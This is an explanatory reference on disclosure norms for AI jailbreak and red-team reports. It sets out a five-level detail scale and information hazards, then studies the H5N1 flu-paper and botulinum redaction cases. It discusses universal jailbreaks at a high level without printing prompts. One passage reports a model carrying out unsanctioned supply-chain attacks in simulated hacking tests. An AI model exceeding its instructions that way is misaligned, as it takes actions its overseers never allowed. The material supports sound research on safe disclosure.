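# How much detail public jailbreak and red-team reports should contain

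## What a red-team report contains and why its detail is disputed

A red-team report describes how testers deliberately tried to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail, and what happened. Companies, governments and outside researchers write these reports about chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems. They often test whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous help from the system, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. They disagree about how much to publish. A full account lets others check the finding and fix the weakness, but it may also help someone exploit it.

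*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later used the term for studying a system from an attacker's side, and AI developers then adopted it. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to test its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

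### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, and developers usually combine several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists among them training the model to refuse, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI is a California research nonprofit that tests how well these safeguards work.

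A jailbreak, or bypass, is a prompting method that gets past the system's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on only one topic, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who finds one can get most of what the developer meant to block.

Testers define "universal" differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, ask for consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries. FAR.AI asks for success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A reader who sees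 only "universal jailbreak found" cannot tell which standard the testers applied.

Safeguards have become harder to beat, though unevenly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. It had also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Red-teaming includes more than searching for jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. For example, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions during simulated hacking exercises. Nobody had jailbroken the model; the testers wanted to see what it would attempt unprompted.

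### Who writes the reports

Developers publish much of their testing in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards and on campaigns by external red-teamers. Government institutes also publish under their own names. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published a short public summary alongside a longer testing report.

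Ahmad and colleagues list outsiders such as academic groups, individual experts in a relevant field, firms that sell red-teaming, and people who enter public contests for prizes. The same organisation can have several roles. For example, FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, tests released models for governments, and publishes its own ranking. Independent researchers often have no contract with anyone.

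A published red-team report is a selection from a private record that is usually much fuller. OpenAI, for example, instructs each red-teamer to document findings. This documentation usually includes the exact prompt and its output, the category of harm, a risk rating, and notes on how the tester arrived at that rating.

Organizations have made that selection in very different ways. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by private companies, and found no standard procedure for reporting. Testers publicly shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six. The AI company Anthropic released a full dataset of 38,961 attacks from one exercise but withheld the specifics of another because it dealt with national security. The survey is small and dates from early 2024, but the contrast within one company suggests that the subject of the test mattered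 more than any general policy on openness.

### Five levels of detail

Arguments about disclosure go wrong when one side uses "publish" to mean releasing a success rate and the other takes it to mean releasing the prompts. This reference uses its own scale, shown below, which no developer or institute has adopted. The right-hand column gives examples from an imaginary report on a harmless system, a bookshop's chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel.

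| Level | What the report contains | The bookshop chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That safeguards failed, and in what area | Testers got the chatbot to reveal endings. |
| 2 | Test design and success rates | Two testers spent a day on 100 novels and obtained 80 endings. |
| 3 | The general kind of weakness | The fault lies in the filter that checks customers' questions. |
| 4 | The specific technique | A description of how the testers worded their questions, full enough for a reader to write similar ones. |
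| 5 | Exact prompts and outputs | The testers' questions and the chatbot's replies, word for word, endings included. |

Detail up to level 3 tells readers about the weakness, while detail from level 4 upward lets them exploit it, at least until the developer fixes it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a skilled reader may work out a technique from a description of the general weakness.

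Reports rarely fit a single level. The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 test covers levels 1 and 2, describing a universal jailbreak for cyber requests that took six hours to develop and worked on every request. FAR.AI reached higher levels in places. It published what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak for each of four models and stated that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack. Its technical report included excerpts from jailbreaks, but FAR.AI withheld some attacks. Anthropic's dataset of attacks belongs at level 5.

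### The bypass and the harmful answer

A report with full transcripts (level 5) contains both the method used to get past the safeguard and the harmful answer the system then gave. Either could do damage, and an author can remove one and keep the other.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of the Grok models. He attached screenshots of harmful responses but redacted the evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, so the company could see that its safeguards had failed without receiving usable instructions. He received only an automated reply. A report can also include the harmful response but omit the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the example of the feedback button in Google's chatbot, which lets users flag an unsafe response but gives them nowhere to describe how they produced it.

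A jailbreak method and the harmful answer it produces call for different handling. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and the published method then loses most of its value against that system. Published weapon instructions remain usable after the fix. But the method may give access to many topics besides the one the answer covers, and an answer that merely repeats a textbook gives a reader little uplift, meaning ability to do something that available sources did not already allow. Guidance from the AAIMES Network, a group of government institutes, also lists dangerous test data and jailbreak methods as separate things to withhold (*What information should AI evaluators share?*).

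### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for this kind of danger, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will do harm or help someone to do it. Bostrom left open how serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a jailbreak an information hazard identifies a risk without weighing it against the benefits of publication.

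Three of his subtypes are relevant to red-team reports. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and would usually include a harmful answer printed in full. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may give a prepared person enough guidance even without specifics. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent way of doing harm, even one that is already public, because this shortens an adversary's long search through the many options.

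On this view, even level 1 carries some risk. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for $24. Publishing that figure embarrasses the developer, but it also shows attackers where to begin. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching, but that does not settle whether publishing details is risky. However, Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the hidden information is valuable. Holding back a publicly known technique could have that effect.

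Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, which matters here because AI systems make things up. If a jailbroken model produces a wrong recipe, the recipe is not an information hazard in his sense, but the jailbreak still is, because it is true that the method works. Telling which answers are correct takes expertise, and Ahmad and colleagues expect the knowledge needed to increase as models improve.

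Embarrassment is harder to classify, because Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes an "embarrassment hazard", and he mentions firms that lose billions when bad news damages their brands. This report uses "information hazard" more narrowly, to mean a risk that true information spreads and lets someone cause harm, so a developer's embarrassment does not count. Otherwise, a company could call any unflattering finding hazardous and ask for silence on safety grounds. Current contracts give this worry some basis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the non-disclosure agreements in developers' reward programmes for jailbreaks protect reputations more than the public. They do this kind of testing themselves and have an interest in freer terms, but they quote a clause from Anthropic's programme that forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. The safety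 case for secrecy is much weaker once a jailbreak no longer works.

Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI use the term for the narrower danger that exposing a jailbreak "that is not yet widely known" can speed up misuse. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) likens the problem to publishing research on biohazards, a field that had a bitter dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012.

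### What detail is for

Detail in a red-team report can help attackers, but it also has at least four legitimate uses, so the risk has to be weighed against the benefits. Those uses do not all require the same level of detail.

One reason to include detail is to let readers check the claim. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find one with FAR.AI's tools. Five days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both statements can be true, because FAR.AI had tested a particular set of attacks. It had said so, which lets readers see how the results fit together. Similarly, UK AISI ran its GPT-6 Astra test with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, and a reader who missed that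 detail would mistake the result for a failure of the safeguards that ordinary users meet. Level 2 detail is enough to catch such misreadings, but repeating the test exactly takes level 4 or 5.

Repairing a system usually requires the most detail in a report. Red-teamers found a category of inputs that evaded DALL-E 2's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. For DALL-E 3, it used red-teamers' prompts as the starting point for repeatable automated tests. People doing this work need to know the technique and often the prompts themselves, but most of them work for the company that owns the system, so a private report can reach them. The case for publishing the detail is stronger when other developers' systems share the weakness and nobody has told them.

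Comparing systems requires testing them under the same conditions. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and found that the cost of a jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold. To interpret that figure, readers need to know what counted as success and how hard the testers tried, but they don't need to see any working prompts.

Policy-makers need even less technical detail, but it must be accurate. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests. Such a major decision depends on how narrow the bypass was and whether it gave real uplift. Feffer and colleagues add two items that reports tended to leave out: the risks testers knowingly did not examine and the full cost of the exercise. Publishing the cost figures in particular would barely help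 an attacker.

Feffer and colleagues ask, in their checklist for future exercises, who will have access to the findings, and they call for a justification whenever testers withhold or delay details. The dispute is over what level of detail keeps a report useful to defenders without helping attackers more, and who should choose that level. The developer has a reputation to protect and the researcher has a discovery to announce, while the people a misused system might harm usually have no say in the decision.

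## The H5N1 flu papers and why their redaction failed

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to publish research on bird flu without the details a reader would need to repeat it. The editors and researchers agreed, on conditions, but by the end of June 2012 the journals had published both papers with methods and data included. Lee's comparison between jailbreaks and hazardous biology leads to this case because the officials tried what people now propose for red-team reports, which is to publish the finding and give the method privately to those who need it. The plan failed largely because nobody could work out how to share the method privately.

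### Two manuscripts and a request

Health officials had worried about H5N1 bird flu since 1997, when it infected people in Asia. The virus rarely infects humans and hardly ever passes between them, but about 60% of people with known infections had died. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments on that question, and the NIH then funded several, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo.

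Both teams produced laboratory viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid based on a milder strain, a difference that later affected the vote. The work was dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, but the NIH had not treated it that way at first. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel, recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

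Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a manuscript to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government referred both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts that advises it on such research. Eight members received the manuscripts by courier in October, with instructions to destroy them after the review, and the rest of the board soon joined in. On 21 November, after five and a half weeks, the board recommended that the journals redact specified details and publish the rest. It had never recommended a restriction before. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later had some regrets about that decision.

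The NIH made the advice public on 20 December in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board wanted the papers to report that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but to leave out the methods and other details that would let someone replicate the experiments. The request had no legal force. On the five-level scale for red-team reports, it would roughly mean publishing levels 1 to 3 and withholding levels 4 and 5.

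Board members explained in *Science* in January 2012 that they had agreed unanimously that the potential harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. Some had needed persuading. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told *Nature*'s reporter that he had considered redaction a slippery slope until he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were public.

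Keim told CIDRAP News, in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), that the details would eventually get out, and he called the advice "a request to postpone". The delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start and leave time for a wider debate. On that account, the redaction was closer to an embargo than to permanent secrecy, so an eventual leak was no objection to it. The board never had the chance to test whether a few months or years of delay would have produced better vaccines.

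Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan for giving the omitted information to every responsible scientist who requested it to protect public health. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, was also looking for a way to give researchers access, and Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The redaction plan therefore depended on controlled access, a system for giving withheld details only to vetted people who need them. The board had recommended such a system, but it did not exist yet. The government said it was working on one. When asked how the distribution would work, Keim said this was "not our job" and might fall to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), as Scientific American reported in *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

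### The Geneva meeting

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. According to the meeting's report, some participants saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with laboratories in many countries. The group also thought that people monitoring the virus in nature needed the information urgently, which left no time to build a system for sharing it confidentially. It accepted that the world might need such a system in future.

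The participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. Neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Casadevall had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact, since work that uses familiar methods is also easy to copy from a full account. Both points can be right, because redaction would mostly have hindered people who could follow a full account but couldn't fill in the gaps themselves. Neither side could measure how many such people there were, or how many of them wanted to do harm.

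The papers were also no longer fully secret. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright pointed out in Butler, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, that many flu researchers had already seen them.

The meeting's conclusions were less authoritative on the danger of misuse than on public health, because most of those present were flu researchers. In a letter to parliament on 7 March, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), six Dutch ministers and state secretaries complained that no experts in security or in preventing the spread of weapons had attended. They wrote that the Netherlands had pressed for a separate assessment of that risk. The meeting was also not unanimous. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group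 extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

### The votes of March 2012

The NIH asked the board to reconsider, and the board met on 29 and 30 March. The researchers had revised their manuscripts to explain the benefits of the work and the safety measures more fully. Members read in silence for two hours and later questioned the researchers. The board also heard new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and national security officials gave it a classified briefing.

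Fouchier's virus now looked somewhat less alarming than it had in the autumn. News reports had described the laboratory strains as both lethal and easily transmissible. But one of the authors clarified that the modified virus killed ferrets only when researchers infected them directly, not when they caught it through the air, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012).

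The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for the split.

| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Were the data "immediately enabling", so that someone could soon misuse them? | No. The changes described did not appear to give a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, in Fouchier's paper. His virus spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain. Kawaoka's data were less enabling because he had used less virulent strains. |
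| Could surveillance use them? | Probably. Knowledge of specific mutations might improve the monitoring of animals and people and help officials choose vaccine strains, though this needed more research. | Not soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread. |
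| What would withholding cost international cooperation? | Potentially a great deal. Other countries might think the United States was keeping back useful health information and become less willing to cooperate. | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of releasing Fouchier's data were unlikely to be fully realised in the near term. |

The disagreement over "immediately enabling" was mostly about how to interpret the same experiments. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data showing that the modified virus was less virulent than its natural parent. Keim said even the twelve who voted for publication were uneasy about the uncertainty. Ferrets are an imperfect model for humans, and the teams had designed their studies to show that transmission was possible, not to measure how deadly the virus was.

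The majority said that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air, so it did not decide that flu research should always appear in full. A slightly different manuscript might have lost the vote. Osterholm, who thought the revisions had not removed his concerns, warned that such a manuscript was coming. He wrote that Fouchier had told the meeting of a further result that would raise the same problem, so dropping redaction had merely "kicked the can down the road".

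In a letter to the NIH that someone leaked to *Nature*, Osterholm also complained that the agenda and the speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. In his view, the speakers were mostly flu researchers with an interest in the result, and nobody from the front line of flu surveillance was there to say whether the data would be useful. Amy Patterson, who oversaw the board for the NIH, rejected the criticism, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). Whatever the organisers intended, the absence of surveillance specialists weakens the majority's case on the second row of the table, because the claim that surveillance would benefit was central to that case.

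HHS and the NIH accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he dealt with another obstacle in the Netherlands.

### How export controls closed off the middle option

Between December and March, the US government looked for a way to share the withheld details with some people and not others. Board members learned at the March meeting that it had not found one. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials told them that legal and security obstacles ruled this out. He told a reporter for GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the only choices left were to publish in full or not at all.

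The main legal obstacle was export control law, which governs the export of goods and knowledge that could help make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt. But Alice Gast, a university president who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. Once they agree to limit access for any reason, they lose it.

Redacting the papers brought them under US export controls, which generally exempt published research. Once both teams agreed to hold back details, they could no longer share those details freely with colleagues overseas. Many of the people who needed them were overseas, because the virus was circulating in Asia and elsewhere, not in the United States. Full publication would remove this restriction, so the law made redaction, the more cautious option, harder to carry out. The National Academies' *Dual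 Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) relays the view of two export lawyers that the sensitivity of information does not determine whether these controls apply.

Governments could license the sharing of details for individual meetings. The Dutch government had licensed a small group to discuss the papers at the Geneva meeting. For the March meeting, the US and Dutch governments issued special licences so that foreign experts could read the revised manuscripts on paper copies that they had to return. Licensing access for laboratories and health ministries around the world, and repeating the process as staff changed and new questions came up, was a much larger undertaking.

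Besides export control, freedom-of-information laws in other countries stood in the way of a quick system for selective release, NIH director Francis Collins told the board. A foreign public laboratory that received the details in confidence might later have to release them on request. Selective release could also disrupt a 2011 international agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and receive benefits in return. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, took redaction to mean that information was being withheld from them.

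Someone would also have had to decide who qualified for access. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to do this, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journal had international readers. An American body would have had trouble persuading other governments that its choices were fair, and no international body existed to make them.

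Keim later said that everyone involved disliked redaction. He said the government "hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it".

Accounts differ on how firmly officials ruled out selective sharing. Imperiale remembered hearing that it "wouldn't be possible". According to the board's November 2012 report, officials had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring one. They had found only that they could not set up controlled access in a few months, during a public dispute and with two journals waiting. This did not show that controlled access could never work, so the case is not a reason not to plan for it. Both the majority and the minority of the board went on to call for such a system, and the board asked the government to develop one quickly.

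In 2012, *Nature*'s editors decided as a general policy not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Campbell later told the National Academies that redaction prevents proper peer review and follow-up research, and that nobody had worked out who would hold the data or who would choose the recipients. Other editors disagreed, and one journal withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013.

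### What NSDD-189 did and did not forbid

American policy on openness in science rests on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. It allows "no restrictions" on the conduct or reporting of federally funded research unless the research is classified or a statute provides otherwise. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, describe this as a binary choice between open publication and classification.

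Classification was not a realistic way to protect the H5N1 papers. Both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, one of them in another country, and people outside the teams had already read the manuscripts. Ebright told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that information "not born classified can't be reborn as classified". He thought the board had reversed itself because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

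But NSDD-189 restrains the government, and the December 2011 request was voluntary, so authors and editors remained free to leave things out. The National Academies' report describes an argument by Imperiale and Relman that the Corson Report, the directive's intellectual basis, had recognised a grey area between open and classified research in which scientists might choose to withhold results. NSDD-189 therefore explains why the government could not simply order a redaction, but not why a redaction that both teams had reluctantly accepted failed. The export rules and the missing access system better explain that failure.

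### The Dutch export licence

While US officials were allowing the papers to be published, the Dutch government held up Fouchier's. Many Dutch officials wanted to prevent publication but had no law designed for doing so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the European Union's 2009 export rules, which cover dangerous flu viruses and technical information about them. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that they saw an export licence as their only option.

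The Dutch government said Fouchier needed a licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because the submission would take controlled information out of the EU. Fouchier thought the officials wanted to act before the American journal acquired a constitutional right to print the paper. He refused to apply at first, saying, "We do not want to create a precedent here" (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he had published without a licence. He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012.

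Erasmus Medical Center then sued to overturn the requirement. It argued that the EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and that Fouchier's work qualified on both counts. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, holding that making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal" that went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The judges said that exceptions to the rules had to be read strictly and that scientists could not decide whether their own work counted as basic.

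Fouchier estimated that the ruling would require permits for hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens across the EU. Because the law covered only listed organisms, it could miss new dangerous ones. Fouchier noted that the list did not include H7N9, a new bird flu strain that had just killed 43 people in China, so the ruling would not affect his plans to study it.

In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence at all. The court reasoned that Erasmus had already received its licence, so it had no case to bring and the lower court should not have heard it. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that most people involved assumed the requirement still applied, and that a scientist who wanted to challenge it would have to go to court before applying for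 a licence. The government likewise told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the judgment left the export-control system in place.

Van der Bruggen raised another problem, which the courts had not addressed. A paper in a Dutch journal formally needs no export licence, but readers abroad can get it within minutes. He said applying the same rule to conference talks and emails would be "a bit ridiculous". Fouchier had already announced his first results in Malta before anyone asked for a licence.

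The export licence was the only measure in this dispute that a government enforced by law against publication, and it did not produce a redacted paper. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, conclude that it delayed publication and complicated the redaction option. Export licensing can only permit or forbid an export, so it is poorly suited to deciding which paragraphs should stay in a paper or who should read them.

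### What changed the outcome

Between November and March the board went from unanimous support for redaction to unanimous support for publishing one paper and a two-thirds vote for publishing the other. The official explanation was new information, and the NIH cited the clarified manuscripts, the views of flu experts, unpublished field data and security information. Kawaoka thought the board better understood the work's public-health value by then. On 29 March the United States had also released a policy requiring federal agencies to review certain risky projects early, and the board said this had informed its thinking.

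The two votes show that those facts did make a difference. Six members opposed one paper and nobody opposed the other, even though every obstacle to selective sharing applied equally to both. The obvious reason is that Kawaoka had worked with a less virulent strain.

The facts cannot explain why the board gave up on redaction. After the votes, Keim and several other members still said they would have preferred to publish with controlled access to certain data. In CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, Imperiale called the lack of a way to share selectively a major factor in the reversal. In November, members like these had weighed full publication against redaction with access for those who needed it, but in March the alternative was suppression. A member could change sides without changing their opinion of the risk, because suppression would have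 denied the data to health officials as well as attackers.

Most plausibly, the missing mechanism ruled out redaction, and the new facts then determined how many members could accept full publication. The revisions to the text probably mattered least. They mainly explained benefits and safety measures, and Relman found nothing in them that reassured him about the virus. This interpretation relies on a few members who spoke to reporters, and the classified briefing may have swayed others for reasons they could not disclose. Osterholm called the briefing useless but said it had influenced many of his colleagues.

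The board's independence was also in question, because the NIH had funded the research, ran the board, and paid for some of its members' work. Imperiale admitted that the thought of upsetting a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had voted his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Nobody has shown that this pressure changed a vote.

### Whether surveillance used the published details

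The majority had predicted that the mutation data would help officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Some doubted this at the time. A 2012 *Nature* analysis that Maher mentions suggested that surveillance programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data.

Later evidence is favourable but limited. A 2017 review, *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, found that this kind of research had informed surveillance and pandemic planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East. Some of the changes the two teams described had also appeared in natural viruses. But the review credits a whole field of experiments, not just the two papers, and does not show that the papers helped officials catch an outbreak sooner.

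Surveillance now relies on published mutations more systematically. *Preparedness, prevention and control related to zoonotic avian influenza*, a European Union scientific opinion of January 2025, shortlists 34 mutations for laboratories to monitor, chosen from the scientific literature with the help of expert judgment. The majority had roughly this use in mind, although the list came more than a decade later and draws on many studies. The delay also fits the minority's narrower claim that the benefits would not arrive soon.

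The H5N1 variant behind the current outbreak has spread worldwide since 2021, killing huge numbers of birds and infecting sea lions, cats, mink and dairy cattle. In *H5N1 2.3.4.4b*, Capelastegui and Goldhill (2025) found some adaptations to mammals, but they had not yet seen the changes that would help the virus attach to human-type receptors. Kawaoka's paper dealt with changes of that kind. Research like his helps virologists know which warning signs to look for, but because this one has not appeared, the outbreak cannot show whether the 2012 papers would have given useful early warning.

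Even clear proof that surveillance laboratories had used the mutations would not settle whether *Science* and *Nature* needed to print them for everyone, because a controlled-access system would have served those laboratories, had anyone managed to build one. Their use of the data is a strong argument against suppression but a much weaker one against the board's original plan.

There is no comparable record of the feared misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in 2018 that as years passed without new biological attacks, concern had shifted from terrorists to laboratory accidents. The absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the two papers added little risk, because such attacks would be rare whatever the journals printed.

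## Withheld data and controlled access in biology since H5N1

In October 2013, sixteen months after *Science* printed Fouchier's paper, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new form of botulinum toxin without the toxin's gene sequence. Their authors had proposed leaving it out. But nobody had arranged a way for other scientists to obtain the sequence, and the lack of such an arrangement had ruled out redacting the flu papers in 2012. More than a year passed before outsiders showed that the toxin was less of a threat than the papers had suggested.

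### The botulinum papers

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had found seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin to treat victims of a possible terrorist attack. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found what looked like an eighth type, which it called type H, in a sample from a sick baby. The team reported that the available antitoxins did not work against it, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

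Arnon feared that someone could use the gene sequence to make a weapon. The journal normally makes authors deposit such sequences in a public database, but its editors waived the rule until someone had developed a countermeasure. David Hooper, one of the editors, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons. Neither did Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

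Early accounts of who decided to withhold the sequence were wrong. The journal's editorial stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts, and the California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of HHS that the government had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The department retracted its statement, and Hooper confirmed that the plan had been Arnon's idea. For about six months, readers had reason to think that a government body had weighed the risk, when only the authors and the journal had done so.

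One of the journal's reviewers had advised against the redaction. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately but thought that the paper without it "provides little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts". The reviewer preferred to wait a year or two for countermeasures and then publish everything. Waiting would have kept the paper whole but delayed the warning that a new toxin existed, and federal officials wanted that warning published.

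Six scientists who had signed the NSABB members' 2012 statement on H5N1 then wrote about the case. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, praised the authors and the journal for carrying out what the board had recommended for the flu papers. They expected the secrecy to be temporary, because an antitoxin seemed feasible within a few years. But they listed several things that nobody had settled:

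- how responsible scientists would get the data, so that they could confirm the work and develop antidotes
- who counted as a responsible scientist
- how anyone would preserve the data for later generations
- whether the withholding would ever expire

They also knew of no formal review by the agencies that enforce export control laws, which had made selective sharing so difficult in 2012. They thought the case would set an important precedent if it turned out to comply with those laws or led the government to change them.

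### What independent tests found

The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists, but he did not. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked repeatedly for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, because without it laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. He also doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone build a weapon.

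Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who had studied these bacteria for 30 years, could not get the strain or the sequence either. His letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), questioned whether the toxin was a new type. The strain also produced ordinary type B toxin in larger amounts, which made it hard to tell which toxin was killing the test mice. It was unclear whether the researchers had checked that their antitoxins worked. Johnson also thought some of their results suggested a hybrid of types A and F. The California department chose not to reply.

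The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could test the claim, but it needed the living strain, which it had first requested in 2011. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked again, to find out whether the stockpiled treatments worked. That September an NIH official wrote to Arnon that if the unproductive exchanges continued he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

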